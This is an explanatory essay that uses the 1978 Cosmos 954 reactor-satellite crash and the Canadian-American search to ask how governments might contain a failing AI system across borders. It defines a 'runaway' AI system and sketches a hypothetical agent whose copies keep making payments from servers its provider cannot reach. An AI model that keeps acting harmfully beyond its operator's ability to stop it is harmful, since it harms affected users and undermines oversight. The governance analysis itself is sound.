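# Operation Morning Light as a Template for Containing a Failing AI System Across Borders

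## The 1978 satellite crash and the question of a runaway AI system

Operation Morning Light was the joint Canadian and American search for the remains of Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor on board that broke up over northern Canada on 24 January 1978. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Operation Morning Light* uses the name only for the first phase of the search, which ended in April when the ice began to break up. It is simpler to use the name for the second phase too, which ran until October, because Canada later billed Moscow for both.

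An AI failure could resemble the 1978 crash, in which a satellite malfunctioned, its operators could not fix it, and the harm fell on Canada, which had no part in building it and knew less about it than either superpower did. If an AI system used in many countries failed in a comparable way, governments would have to warn one another, stop the system and find out what it had already done. Whether the Canadian and American response in 1978 could serve as a template may well differ from one part of that response to another.

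### A reactor in low orbit

Cosmos 954 was a naval spy satellite that tracked ships, above all American aircraft carriers, with a radar that worked through cloud. *Operation Morning Light* (Dean and Lackenbauer, 2018), which introduces the Canadian military's own report on the search, explains this purpose. Such a radar has to fly low because the echo weakens with the fourth power of the distance, so a target twice as far away returns a sixteenth of the echo. At roughly 250 km up, the air would still drag on large solar panels, so the Soviet designers used a small reactor for power. Dean and Lackenbauer put its fuel at about 45.5 kg of uranium, enriched to 90 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, gives 45 kg and other accounts about 50. Moscow never released an official figure, according to *Cosmos 954 downfalls* by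 the French environmental group Robin des Bois. At the end of a mission, the reactor was supposed to separate and climb to a "disposal orbit" about 1,000 km up, where it would circle for five or six centuries while much of its radioactivity died away. On 6 January 1978 the satellite began to tumble, and the CIA judged in *Cosmos 954* (1978) that the Soviets then had no way to boost the reactor. The CIA did not know the cause. The satellite might have used up the gas that kept it steady, or lost pressure in a collision, as the Soviet news agency TASS suggested.

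The satellite came down eighteen days later. The reactor compartment failed 55 to 60 km above the ground and spilled its fuel along a strip running some 600 km east from Great Slave Lake, in Canada's Northwest Territories. President Jimmy Carter offered help, Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau accepted, and American specialists, about 120 at the peak, joined Canadian soldiers and scientists in temperatures that dropped below -40°C. Most of the Americans came from the Nuclear Emergency Search Team (NEST), which the US Department of Energy kept ready to find lost or stolen nuclear material. Transport aircraft with gamma-ray detectors flew a grid over the strip, and helicopters then carried recovery crews to the places where radiation readings had spiked. Some of the debris they brought back was radioactive enough to kill. In 1981 the Soviet Union paid Canada three million Canadian dollars.

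### Hosted models, open-weight models and agents

An AI model is stored as a large file of numbers, called weights, which its maker sets by training the model on data. A widely deployed AI system is a product, such as a chatbot or a programming tool, that runs on such a model and that people in many places use at the same time. Because they all depend on one model, its faults can affect them all. Unlike a satellite, which falls in one place, a bad change to a popular model can reach users in dozens of countries on the same afternoon.

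What anyone can do about a faulty AI model depends greatly on where its files are kept. A hosted model runs only on computers that its provider controls or rents. Users send requests and receive output over the internet but never hold the files, so the provider can, at least in principle, alter the model or take it out of service for everyone. Anyone can download and run the files of an open-weight model. Its maker can publish a corrected version and urge people to switch, but it cannot withdraw every copy, and by then some users will have modified theirs. A government can reach the operator of a hosted model by calling one company, while an open-weight model may have thousands of operators, most of them unknown to its maker.

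An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions by itself, such as sending email or making purchases, through accounts that a user has connected. It can use either a hosted model or an open-weight one. Agents raise the stakes because a person has to act on a chatbot's bad advice before it has any effect, whereas an agent that makes the same mistake has already sent the email or moved the money.

In September 2026 Meta, the owner of Facebook, launched Muse, a personal agent of this kind. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says it "proactively helps people meet their goals". CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people set up accounts in about six weeks in the US and Canada, the two countries that searched for Cosmos 954. The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, which used internal company data from a few weeks after the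 launch, reports that a little over 3 million people gave Muse at least one instruction a week. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later said that about a quarter of those who had set it up used it every day, which would be about 2.5 million people.

The access those people give the agent matters as much as how many of them there are. Сизов (2026) reports in *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*, a Ukrainian news item, that they connect their email and calendars and let the agent buy things through Plaid, a service that links apps to bank accounts. Meta also plans a version in which even Meta can't see a user's content. That is good for privacy, but it could leave the company with less to tell a government that asked what a faulty agent had done.

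### When a system has run away

In this comparison with the 1978 crash, a runaway AI system is a deployed system that keeps acting harmfully and that its operator cannot promptly correct or stop. The operator is the company or state that runs the system and knows most about it. An ordinary bug can make a system meet this definition, even if the system has no plans of its own and resists no one.

Suppose an update causes an agent to misread invoices and pay them twice, for customers in thirty countries. If the provider notices in the morning and restores the old version by noon, the system has not run away, though the provider owes some people money. It has run away if the old version turns out to have the same fault and copies of the agent keep making payments from servers the provider cannot reach. What counts as "promptly" depends on how fast the harm accumulates. A day may be tolerable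 for an agent that sends clumsy emails, but it is far too long for one that moves money.

The definition excludes several things that people might loosely call an AI system out of control. In an outage, the harm comes from the system's absence and the remedy is to restore it, whereas a runaway system has to be stopped. When a fraudster has a chatbot write convincing letters, that is misuse of a system that works as its maker built it, and the response starts with the fraudster, whose account the provider can close. The distinction is less clear if an intruder takes over an agent and the operator cannot lock the intruder out. A foreign government that sees only the effects might be unable to tell a hijacked agent from a defective one for days.

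Some systems are merely wrong. A model that gives millions of people the same false answer about a medicine may do a lot of damage, but it does so through people who believe it, and the provider can normally fix or withdraw it. A wrong system becomes a runaway one when it acts on its errors and the operator cannot stop it.

Hosted and open-weight models reach that point differently. A hosted model reaches it only if the provider loses control of the system while it is doing harm. The maker of an open-weight model gives up the power to stop it on release, so harmful behaviour alone is nearly enough. Anyone running a copy can still switch off that copy, but no one can switch off all the others.

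Cosmos 954 fits the definition of a runaway AI system from 6 January onwards if "satellite" replaces "AI system", because it kept falling and its operator could not raise its orbit. Unlike the satellite, which could fall only once, a faulty AI agent can repeat its mistake for as long as it runs.

### Five parts of the 1978 arrangement

The Canadian and American response in 1978 can be divided into five parts, each of which a later arrangement for AI could copy, adapt or drop.

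1. Early detection. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint American and Canadian organisation that tracks objects in orbit, noticed the satellite losing height well before it fell. An outsider could see the failure without the operator's help.
2. Notification, which means telling another government about a danger that may reach its territory. Washington told Ottawa only days before the crash, and Moscow did not warn Ottawa at all. No rule obliged either of them to, or so Sweden's foreign minister complained in remarks that CIA's *COSMOS 954, Crash of a RORSAT* (1978) collected along with other foreign reactions.
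3. An offer of help that the affected state accepted. Canada's statement of claim, which appears in JAXA's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), on the Japanese space agency's website, dates the American offer to within minutes of the re-entry. The Soviet ambassador offered specialists later the same day. Canadian officials replied that what they urgently needed was answers to their questions about the satellite.
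4. A joint search under one lead government. The Americans reported to the Canadian Forces on arrival, according to a fact sheet from the NNSS, a US Department of Energy site in Nevada. Canada's nuclear regulator, the Atomic Energy Control Board (AECB), had responsibility for recovering the debris.
5. A claim for costs. Canada sent the Soviet Union a bill for about six million Canadian dollars, relying chiefly on a 1972 treaty that makes a state liable for damage its space objects cause on the ground, and settled for half.

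The two governments largely improvised this arrangement, even though the American search teams had weeks to prepare. In Canada, no single federal department was responsible for such an event, according to the Government of Canada's *Previous nuclear incidents and accidents*. The IAEA calls the crash the world's first experience of an uncontrolled re-entry with radioactive material on board. Dean and Lackenbauer make the narrower claim that Cosmos 954 was the first nuclear-powered craft to crash by accident on another state's territory, although six others had come back to Earth before it.

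The parts of the response depended on one another. Detection allowed Washington to inform its allies and gave NEST time to load its equipment onto aircraft, so Carter could offer useful help on the morning of the crash. Dean and Lackenbauer considered a professional and systematic search essential to getting compensation from the Soviet Union. An arrangement for AI that borrowed only the claim for costs, for example, would still need a way to establish what the system had done and to whom.

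### What would make it a template

People disagreed about the wider use of Morning Light almost as soon as it ended. Dean and Lackenbauer record that the Canadian Forces treated the operation as a template for responding to air disasters in northern Canada, with Yellowknife as the base, and that a 2004 military exercise rehearsed the search for a foreign satellite in the Arctic. In 1983 C.A. Morrison, the operation's official historian, called it "a prototype for probable future nuclear accidents involving satellites". Lieutenant Colonel E.D. Champagne, who had reviewed a draft history two years earlier, saw less value in drawing lessons because "it'll never happen again".

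All of them had in mind a case like the original, with wreckage on Canadian soil, most likely in the cold. Software that fails in several countries at once differs much more from the original, so the test has to be stricter. Each of the five parts counts as a template only if it would work for a new kind of failure without depending on luck or on features specific to debris.

Luck played a large role in 1978. The satellite's path also crossed Australia, Britain, Japan and New Zealand, but it came down in a thinly settled part of Canada, a close American ally with its own transport aircraft and radiation experts. The American participants wrote in their report, which Dean and Lackenbauer quote, that Canada probably offered "the best of international assistance conditions that we could ever expect to encounter". If the reactor had fallen on a state that distrusted Washington, that state might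 have responded more slowly to the American offer of help, or refused it.

The features peculiar to debris are easier to overlook because they helped the operation without anyone having to arrange them. Wreckage falls along a track determined by the orbit and stays where it lands. If it is radioactive, a detector in an aircraft 1,000 feet up can find it, and it becomes less dangerous with time. The traces of a faulty AI agent are spread across mailboxes and payment records at many companies, and there is no equivalent of an aerial survey to find them. Canada led the operation because the debris lay in its territory, but if an agent failed in ten countries, ten governments would have much the same right to take charge.

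A part of the template can also apply to one kind of AI system but not another. A claim for costs, for example, requires someone to bill. A hosted model has an identifiable provider, but an open-weight model that strangers have downloaded, altered and passed on may not.

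## Who knew Cosmos 954 was falling, and when Canada was told

Eleven weeks before Cosmos 954 fell, American trackers noticed that it was losing height. The Canadian government learned of the danger five days before the crash, and some of the Canadian agencies that had to deal with the wreckage learned of it afterwards. Much of the American account comes from Gus Weiss, a special assistant to the US Secretary of Defense. Dean and Lackenbauer quote his 1978 article and reprint his list of dates. For the Canadian dates, they rely mainly on a summary that the AECB issued in January 1979.

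### From a sagging orbit to a lost satellite

On 7 November 1977, NORAD detected that Cosmos 954's orbit was slowly decaying and began to plot when and where the satellite might come down. Three men at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California did most of the calculations, using a supercomputer.

That first date has limited significance, because a satellite flying this low always loses some height to the air and the CIA did not yet expect a crash. The CIA's *Status of Soviet RORSAT* (1977), a note dated 5 December, reported no significant change as of 28 November. The agency's analysts expected the reactor to climb to its disposal orbit as usual and believed that a failsafe would start the climb once certain conditions were met.

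Other officials in Washington worried sooner. Weiss records that Pentagon staff alerted Admiral Murphy, the deputy under secretary for policy, on 1 December. The Department of Energy began planning on 6 December. On 19 December the National Security Council (NSC), the White House body for foreign policy and defence, formed a working group from the State, Defense and Energy departments, the CIA and several other agencies. It put NEST on alert in case radioactive debris landed in the United States. Weiss wrote that a quick scan of the literature had found no standard answer to the problem, or even a standard way of posing it.

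A crash became certain when Cosmos 954 went out of control on 6 January. The Americans learned of the loss of control through intelligence sources and predicted that the satellite would re-enter on 23 or 24 January.

### Why trackers could name the day but not the place

A satellite in a low orbit circles the Earth in about ninety minutes and crosses some 450 km of ground every minute. The thin air slows it a little on each pass, which drops it into denser air that slows it more. Trackers can estimate the day it will fall by measuring how fast its orbit is shrinking. They cannot be much more precise until the last hours, because the density of the upper atmosphere varies and the drag on a tumbling satellite changes as it turns.

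On 17 January, the CIA's *Status Report on Soviet RORSAT* (1978) forecast re-entry on or about 23 January. This was off by only a day, but in a day the satellite made about sixteen orbits. The Earth turned some 22 degrees beneath it during each one, so it passed over or near most countries outside the polar regions.

The evening after the crash, Charles Sheldon, who had studied Soviet satellites for the Library of Congress, explained on the American television news programme *The MacNeil/Lehrer Report* (1978) why it was hard to predict where the satellite would come down. Once trackers knew which orbit would be the last, they could map its path, but an error of a few minutes made the difference between the Queen Charlotte Islands, off Canada's Pacific coast, and Hudson Bay. According to the programme, American trackers had predicted re-entry at around 6:50 a.m. Eastern time, and a policeman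 near Yellowknife saw the burning satellite at 6:53. In three minutes the satellite covered about 1,400 km over the ground, more than twice the length of the strip that the teams later searched. Even records made after the event differ by five minutes on when the satellite was near the Queen Charlotte Islands. Canada's claim gives 6:53, and Weiss gives 6:58.

*Time* magazine's *Cosmos 954: An Ugly Death* (1978) reported that American space scientists admitted the satellite would have come down near New York if it had made one more pass. That would have been about ninety minutes after the actual re-entry at 6:53 a.m., or around 8:23, during the city's morning commute.

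A government that wants to warn only the country in danger therefore has to wait until the warning is nearly useless. If it warns earlier, it has to warn many countries, most of which will turn out to have been safe.

### What Moscow told Washington

Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, put the first questions to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, on 12 January. Two days later the Soviets confirmed that they had lost control of the satellite and that it carried a nuclear power source. Brzezinski asked for more information on 17 January. According to *The MacNeil/Lehrer Report*, he wanted to be sure that the reactor would not cause a nuclear explosion. The Soviets replied on 19 January that the reactor would not go critical (start a self-sustaining chain reaction) and that its designers had meant it to disintegrate on the way down. The Americans asked again for news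 on 22 January and heard the next day that the satellite would come down on the 24th.

In these answers, the Soviets were honest about the main point but vague about everything else. They called the power plant "explosive-proof" but conceded that, because the satellite had lost pressure, pieces might reach the ground and cause "insignificant local contamination", which would call for "limited usual measures of cleaning up". One American official said he did not know what the usual measures were for a reactor that fell from space. Still, Dean and Lackenbauer think the planners took some comfort from knowing the reactor was supposed to burn up.

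It is less clear whether Moscow told Washington how much uranium was on board. Annie Jacobsen writes in her book *Area 51*, in a passage reproduced in Isegoria's *A sensationalized leak would disturb the public in unforeseeable ways* (2025), that the Soviets told Brzezinski it was 110 pounds (50 kg). Weiss's list of the Soviet answers includes no such figure.

The CIA noted in its March 1978 summary that there was "no apparent Soviet interest" in the satellite between 11 and 14 January, when the first exchange took place. It also noted that Soviet and other Warsaw Pact troops held chemical, biological and radiological exercises from 16 to 19 January, "possibly in preparation" for the re-entry. The link to the re-entry was a guess, since armies hold such exercises anyway. If it was right, the Soviet Union was preparing its own side in the same week that it left Canada to find out from the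 United States.

### Whom Washington told

Weiss said that choosing whom to warn was the part of the affair that no one should have to decide. "Who should be informed by the United States, if anybody?" he asked. The Americans had not caused the problem but knew about it, and telling each additional government raised the chance of a leak. Jacobsen quotes Weiss comparing the attempt to predict the public's reaction to "playing night baseball with the lights out".

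The group decided to notify allies and some countries that had special relationships with Washington, such as those that hosted tracking stations. The White House briefed six leaders of Congress on 17 and 18 January, and the allies heard on the 18th. According to Weiss, governments everywhere were grateful to the State Department, although some were intensely upset at the slightest chance of a reactor landing on their territory.

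The United States chose which countries to warn based more on friendly relations than on their exposure to the falling satellite, and the governments it left out noticed. The CIA's *Reaction to the Cosmos 954 Accident* (1978), written two weeks after the crash, reports that South Korean officials wondered how Washington had made its choices. The Spanish press inferred that Spain, which had an important treaty with the United States but did not belong to NATO, was a second-class ally. Some Spanish commentators credited Moscow with consistency because it had warned nobody.

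Even that may not be quite right. West German spokesmen at first said that both the United States and the Soviet Union had informed Bonn. The Austrian chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, admitted that an informant he would not name had told him in advance, and said that Austria's embassy in Moscow had confirmed it. A Frankfurt newspaper reported that Bonn had passed the warning on to Switzerland, Austria and Spain. Italy went on a three-day nuclear alert.

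So the news spread well beyond Washington's list, but the American public heard nothing official until the satellite was down. This is some evidence against Weiss's fear of a leak, but six days is a short time to keep a secret, and the same governments might not have stayed quiet for a month.

### How much time each party had

The dates, nearly all of them from Dean and Lackenbauer, give the following lead times, counted back from 24 January.

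| Who | When they first knew | Days before the crash |
|---|---|---|
| NORAD (decaying orbit only) | 7 November | 78 |
| Senior Pentagon official | 1 December | 54 |
| US Department of Energy | 6 December | 49 |
| White House working group | 19 December | 36 |
| Soviet operators (loss of control) | 6 January | 18 |
| Leaders of Congress | 17–18 January | 6–7 |
| American allies, by Weiss's account | 18 January | 6 |
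| Canadian government, by its own | 19 January | 5 |
| Canadian regional commanders and NAST | 20 January | 4 |
| Edmonton air base and several civilian departments | 23 January | 1 or less |
| Other Canadian agencies | after the crash | none |

Weiss writes that the allies were told on 18 January, but the Canadians say they were told on the 19th. A message that arrived in the evening and reached the right official the next morning could explain the difference.

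The delay inside Canada is harder to excuse. The Department of National Defence alerted its regional commanders and NAST within a day. But Colonel D.F. Garland, who commanded the Edmonton base and would lead the operation, heard only on 23 January that the satellite would cross his search-and-rescue region. At the same point, NAST went on two-hour standby and the prime minister's office began calling civilian departments. Four of Ottawa's five days of warning had passed before most of the people who would do the work knew they might be needed.

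The short notice hardly slowed the first Canadian arrivals. Government scientists from Canada reached Edmonton in the middle of the morning on 24 January, at about the same time as the Americans, who had been preparing for seven weeks. But Canadian departments had trouble combining their efforts, and Morrison, the official historian, blamed this on the last-minute notice.

Canadian ministers did not publicly complain about Washington. Barney Danson, the defence minister, told the House of Commons that he, Trudeau and their staffs had been "kept fully informed at each stage of the operation". The CIA found that some Canadian newspapers and broadcasters thought the Americans should have called earlier. It also collected a passage from the *Guardian* in Britain, which said Washington had taken almost three weeks to tell other governments after first seeing that an accident was possible. By Weiss's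 dates, the delay was twelve days if it began with the loss of control, and a month if it began with the working group.

### Was any of it agreed in advance?

NORAD is the best evidence for the common description of Morning Light, in which the two governments shared information under arrangements they had agreed beforehand. Trudeau said afterwards that the Americans "went beyond their obligation as partners in NORAD", so he evidently thought that they had some obligation but did more than it required.

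NORAD, a joint US-Canadian command, saw the orbit decaying on 7 November, but Canada learned of the danger only on 19 January, probably because the orbital data alone revealed little of it. Sheldon said that these data were unclassified and that people who followed satellites had them in many countries. Ottawa lacked the other facts Washington knew from its intelligence and from Dobrynin: that the satellite carried a reactor, that nobody could move it to safety, and that it would come down within days. The Americans could choose whether to share them.

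Weiss's question about whom to inform, "if anybody", is the strongest evidence against a prior agreement. He would not have needed to ask it if a rule had obliged Washington to warn Ottawa. The arrangements for help were also new. On 17 January, a week before the crash, Brzezinski signed a memorandum that made the Department of Energy responsible for a clean-up in the United States and the State Department responsible for requests from abroad. These were American arrangements, made on the assumption that a foreign government would have to ask for help.

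Participants remembered it the same way. Lieutenant General William Carr, then head of Canada's Air Command, wrote that the operation had "no historical precedent" and praised the "spontaneous cooperation" between the two sides. Morrison described much trial and error, and two to three weeks of crisis management. According to the Edmonton base's report, American and Canadian responsibilities "became well defined in the early days" of the search, so they were not well defined before it. The report also recommended planning the whole interdepartmental task force in advance next time.

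NATO does not seem to have had a procedure either. A week after the crash, the Dutch representative on its political committee thanked the Americans for their warning and asked the alliance to consider how members could exchange information about future incidents. Helmut Sonnenfeldt, a former NSC official, told *The MacNeil/Lehrer Report* that Washington and Moscow had agreements to contact each other quickly about certain kinds of accident, but none in this field.

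None of these accounts names a Canadian-American agreement, on civil emergencies or on accidents with nuclear weapons, that covered a foreign satellite. A general promise of mutual help might have applied, but nobody seems to have invoked one. The two countries did have joint tracking, trained teams and leaders who could telephone each other, and those mattered a great deal, but the warning was not pre-agreed. Washington chose whom to warn and did so late, and anyone who takes 1978 as a model for AI has to account for that.

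### The argument over telling the public

The American government said nothing to its own public until the satellite had come down. Its experts reasoned that people could do nothing useful to prepare, since nobody could say when or where the satellite would land.

Sonnenfeldt defended the silence on television the next evening. He argued that early publicity might have caused panic, especially because the story combined satellites and nuclear energy, and that officials needed quiet while they explored whether anything could still stop the crash. He called the silence a judgment call and thought it was the right one. He accepted that the government should probably have spoken up if it had been fairly certain that cities were in danger, but he believed that such danger had become unlikely. Sheldon agreed that it made no sense "to stir up the whole world" before anyone knew which hemisphere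 the satellite would hit.

Sonnenfeldt's last point does not fit the tracking data. Nobody could rule out an impact on a city until the satellite was down, and one more orbit could have brought it down near New York.

Richard Pollock, director of Critical Mass, a consumer group that Ralph Nader had organised, thought that federal officials had handled the affair well among themselves but badly with everyone else. He said that no state official had known, although state health and civil defence departments would have had to respond if the reactor had come down in their states. He also wanted officials to explain what they did not know as readily as what they did.

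Pollock's group estimated that the satellite's reactor could have caused about forty deaths from direct exposure in a city and as many as 400 later deaths from cancer. It got these figures by scaling down the results of a federal study of accidents at nuclear power stations, because the satellite carried about one eightieth as much uranium. This method is crude and probably overestimates the deaths, since the danger from a used reactor depends mostly on how much power it ran at and for how long, and this small one had run for about four months.

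Pollock's criticism of false certainty was better supported. Brzezinski told the public there was "no danger". Pollock recalled that Canada's defence minister put the chance that the public would be unharmed at 90 to 98 percent before any search had produced results. Jim Lehrer, the programme's presenter, opened by saying that the whole satellite had burned up before anything hit the ground. Three days later, two travellers crossing the frozen Thelon River by dog sled found charred metal struts sticking out of the ice.

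Withholding the news from the general public is much easier to justify than withholding it from the people who would have to respond. A family in Chicago could have done little with the news that a reactor might fall somewhere on Earth in six days, but a state health department could have found its radiation meters and worked out whom to call. The Canadian agencies that learned of the satellite after it had landed could have done the same.

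### What Moscow told Ottawa

Canada received its first answers from the Soviet Union after the crash, and they were worse than those the United States had received before it. On 24 January a Canadian official told the Soviet ambassador that Canada was surprised that it had received no notice, gave him a list of questions about the satellite and its reactor, and asked for urgent, precise replies. Canada later cited the lack of notice in its claim for clean-up costs. The statement of claim, which JAXA reproduces, also includes what the ambassador said when he returned later that day.

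He said that Moscow had expected the satellite to enter the dense atmosphere on 24 January, and that some parts might fall around the Aleutian Islands. Those islands, part of Alaska, are roughly 3,000 km from Great Slave Lake, and a satellite covers that distance in about seven minutes. He expected no sizeable hazard, because the reactor was built to be destroyed completely in the atmosphere, though he said there might be "insignificant local pollution" that would need "very limited measures of disactivation".

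This is nearly what Moscow had already told Washington. It could have given Ottawa the same few sentences days before the crash without revealing anything its main rival didn't already know. By Weiss's account, Brzezinski informed the Soviets that their satellite had landed in Canada. Moscow first publicly acknowledged that something was wrong in a TASS statement, also on the 24th.

Canada repeated its questions on 27 January, 8 February, 28 February and 13 April. The Soviet embassy sent some information on 21 March, 56 days after the first request, and more on 31 May, 127 days after it. Canadian officials found the second note more useful in deciding what to do, but the first phase of the search had ended nearly six weeks before it arrived.

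The assurance about burning up was partly true. Canadian scientists concluded that the core had broken apart and that most of the uranium had stayed in the upper atmosphere. But about 3,500 particles that looked like remnants of the fuel reached the ground, along with larger pieces. On 4 February a recovery team found beryllium rods and cylinders in the snow, with readings above 100 roentgens an hour. A health physicist with the regulator later said that a person who spent two hours holding an object that gave off 200 roentgens an hour would probably die.

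In the note of 21 March, the embassy explained that the core had a beryllium reflector, which sends escaping neutrons back into the fuel. The reflector was designed to be destroyed first on re-entry, followed by the core. By then the Canadians had held beryllium from the satellite for more than six weeks, and some of it looked remarkably fresh.

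## How Canadian and American teams found the debris

President Carter offered help by telephone on the morning of 24 January, and Prime Minister Trudeau accepted at once. Canada turned down the Soviet offer that followed, according to *Cleaning up Cosmos* (Power and Keeling, 2018), a history based mainly on government archives.

Trudeau had good reason to say yes quickly. NAST, the Canadian team, sent 22 people to Yellowknife that morning, but its members were part-time volunteers from the armed forces with some extra training. NEST was a standing organisation, and by 22 January its crews were on two-hour alert with their equipment aboard four transport aircraft in Washington, California and Nevada.

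Accounts differ on how quickly the Americans arrived. Dean and Lackenbauer write that the Americans were in Edmonton by mid-morning on the day of the crash and that their number peaked at 120 two weeks later. Grasty, a Canadian government scientist who took part, wrote in *The Search for COSMOS-954* (1980) that about 120 arrived on the evening of the crash. An advance party in the morning and a larger group at night would explain part of the difference.

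### Who led what

The Canadian military ran the operation under Colonel Garland, who commanded about 250 military personnel and thirteen aircraft from his base in Edmonton. The AECB was responsible for recovering, transporting and storing the debris, and the Department of Energy, Mines and Resources managed the aerial search for radioactivity. The two bodies supplied about thirty civilian scientists and technicians. Power and Keeling write that the AECB joined only towards the end of the first phase, but two of its staff led the team that found the beryllium rods on 4 February.

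NEST did the specialist work under Canadian command. Its experts calculated where pieces of different weights would have landed, operated detectors and analysed the data. Some also went out with the ground teams.

Dean and Lackenbauer write that Canada's old worries about American activity in its North played no part in the operation, but Power and Keeling found traces of those worries. Canadian officials wanted the search to look Canadian, so they insisted on loading the American detectors onto Canadian aircraft, which delayed the first flights. The American scientists stayed in the background and left the announcements to the Canadians.

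### How the search worked

Above all, the searchers feared that the reactor core had come down in large pieces. The CIA's *RORSAT ENTERS IN CANADA* (1978), written the day after the crash, warned that fuel discs would be lethal within ten feet if they landed intact.

NORAD projected that the debris would lie in a strip about 600 km long and 50 km wide, from Great Slave Lake to Baker Lake. The analysts expected the largest objects at the eastern end, near Baker Lake, because heavy fragments travel farther than light ones, which lose speed quickly in the air.

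Hercules transport aircraft then flew back and forth over the strip at 1,000 feet. After each flight of 12 to 14 hours, the aircraft refuelled, changed crews and left again. By 28 January they had covered the whole strip at least once.

The aircraft carried gamma-ray spectrometers. A crystal in each one flashes when a gamma ray strikes it, and more energetic rays produce brighter flashes. Each radioactive substance emits gamma rays at characteristic energies, so a count of flashes sorted by brightness, called a spectrum, shows which substances lie below. Ordinary rock also emits gamma rays because it contains potassium, uranium and thorium, so crews searching only for strong radiation would have repeatedly detected granite.

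To tell debris from naturally radioactive rock, the operators watched a ratio, usually the number of low-energy rays divided by the number of high-energy ones. In a memoir, the engineer who led the design of a Canadian spectrometer used in the search credits this advice to Thane Hendricks, NEST's chief data processor (Bristow, 1995). Suppose that ordinary rock gives 1,000 low-energy counts and 100 high-energy counts, a ratio of 10. Rock three times as radioactive gives 3,000 and 300, so the ratio is still 10. A reactor fragment lying on the ordinary rock might add 500 counts, nearly all of them at low energies. The ratio then rises to about 15, although the total count is less than half that of the more radioactive rock.

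Power and Keeling report that the airborne detectors worked well only over frozen lakes and rivers, and that mineral deposits on land often caused false readings. Fortunately, water covers almost half the area.

Each hour of flying produced data that took a computer about four hours to analyze, so three aircraft flying twelve hours each recorded six days' worth of computer work. NEST had brought two vans equipped for this analysis, but the tapes soon piled up. Bristow spent three days rewriting his own instrument's software so that it could read its tapes after a flight. The new version stopped wherever the ratio jumped, subtracted the natural spectrum recorded just before, and printed what remained. Sometimes the printout identified the object, so the recovery crews knew what they were going to pick up. Beryllium rods from the reactor, for example, always carried traces of cobalt-60.

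A helicopter with a less sensitive detector then went to find the spot again and mark it. The markers were condoms filled with coloured dye, which burst on the frozen snow and left a splash that crews could see from the air. The military ordered several thousand and set up a production line to fill them. A second helicopter brought a team of three, who searched on foot with hand-held instruments and packed what they found in lead-lined containers. The debris went to Edmonton and then to a nuclear laboratory at Whiteshell in Manitoba, which carried out more than 4,700 analyses.

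For the first weeks, teams had no lead-lined containers and put fragments in cans of water. Later they had some lead-lined containers, but never enough. One piece was so radioactive that it stayed on the ground until the University of Alberta had designed a container for it.

Crews had trouble finding the same place twice because snow hid the few landmarks and parts of the area had never been mapped in detail. Helicopter pilots sometimes ended up more than a hundred miles off course. From 3 February the crews used an American system of two radio beacons, set on high ground 20 to 50 km apart, which located a hit to within 200 metres. When one beacon failed, a Hercules crew spent about six hours circling the other one and looking for it with binoculars.

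### A false alarm and an instrument nobody had planned for

The first hit the government announced was a false alarm. An American spectrometer recorded a spike, and the team told Ottawa it was almost certainly real. Barney Danson, the defence minister, declared it proof that the satellite had landed in Canada, joking that it was either debris or "the greatest uranium mine in the world". *'Contact' may be satellite debris*, a newspaper report from 27 January 1978, shows that even a genuine hit would have been awkward, because officials of both countries had said there was little chance of anything reaching the ground.

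The spike was electrical interference, probably from the aircraft's own radio. Admiral Falls, the head of the Canadian armed forces, withdrew the claim at a second press conference but then overcorrected, saying, "I still feel it unlikely that anything has landed." Both men had treated a single ambiguous reading as conclusive.

Some of the American equipment was not suited to the cold. NEST's regular job was to check for radiation leaks after underground weapons tests in Nevada, and it carried its detectors in thinly insulated pods on the outside of helicopters. A sudden drop to -40°C could crack the detectors' crystals. The Canadian military solved the problem by putting the instruments inside Hercules aircraft. High-altitude U-2s and an American aircraft built to detect nuclear explosions also sampled the air but found no radioactivity.

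The first confirmed find came from an instrument that no one had planned to use in the search. The Geological Survey of Canada, which had mapped natural radioactivity from the air for ten years, had just finished a new spectrometer and had flown it once. Bristow recalls that his colleague Grasty went to the Edmonton base and discovered that no one there knew about the survey's work. The request for help reached Ottawa on the morning of 25 January. That evening, Bristow and another colleague covered the spectrometer with a plastic sheet and towed it through a snowstorm to a waiting military aircraft.

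On the night of 26 January the spectrometer flew again, this time with Canadian journalists on board, and recorded a jump in the ratio near Snowdrift, a Dene community on Great Slave Lake now called Łutsel K'e. Nobody could check the reading for hours because Bristow, the only person who knew how the machine arranged its data on tape, had already left on the next flight. He got back at about 2:30 a.m. on 28 January, by his timetable, and sat down with Hendricks in one of the American vans. Their printout showed lanthanum-140, which forms when uranium atoms split and disappears within months, so the material on the ice must have come from a reactor that had run very recently.

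The American team could read the Canadian tape in its van because both teams happened to have bought the same make of minicomputer. Bristow has a stake in his own machine's success, but Dean and Lackenbauer also credit the Geological Survey with the first detections. The work was done well, but it depended on a scientist's curiosity and the chance match between computers, so anyone copying the operation would have to list in advance who owns useful instruments and agree on how to record data.

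The two most famous pieces of the satellite were found without the detectors. Later on 28 January, on the Thelon River, the two travellers with the dog sled came across the struts that searchers nicknamed "the antlers". A search aircraft had flown low over their party's cabin two nights before, but the aerial survey had registered no hit in the area. The "stovepipe", a crushed metal cylinder, was not radioactive, and an aircrew spotted it by eye. It weighed 17.7 kg, more than a quarter of the total weight recovered.

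The travellers had reported their find by radio, and journalists who were listening in tried to charter aircraft to the site. Garland had four paratroopers dropped there to guard it because nobody yet knew whether the reactor core lay under the ice. Doctors found that the travellers had absorbed about as much radiation as they would from one or two X-rays.

### Winnipeg, Ottawa and the loss of the specialists

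The two countries worked together more smoothly than the Canadian departments worked with each other. The Edmonton base's report on the operation, which Dean and Lackenbauer published, found two serious faults on the Canadian side and none in the partnership with the Americans.

Canada had no single line of command. Military personnel reported to Air Command in Winnipeg, where officers reassessed each message before passing it on. Civilians from the defence department, the AECB and the other agencies reported directly to their own headquarters in Ottawa. These separate channels slowed decisions, and an official in Ottawa could learn of a find from a scientist before the military, which was in charge, had reported it.

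The trouble showed most in dealings with the press. A brigadier general in Ottawa had to brief journalists every morning, and several times they asked him about events he had not heard of. He demanded that the searchers send him all their information daily. They objected that they had too few people to spare any for writing reports. According to Bristow, the argument ended in a sensible compromise, but only after the general lost his temper in front of the interpreter.

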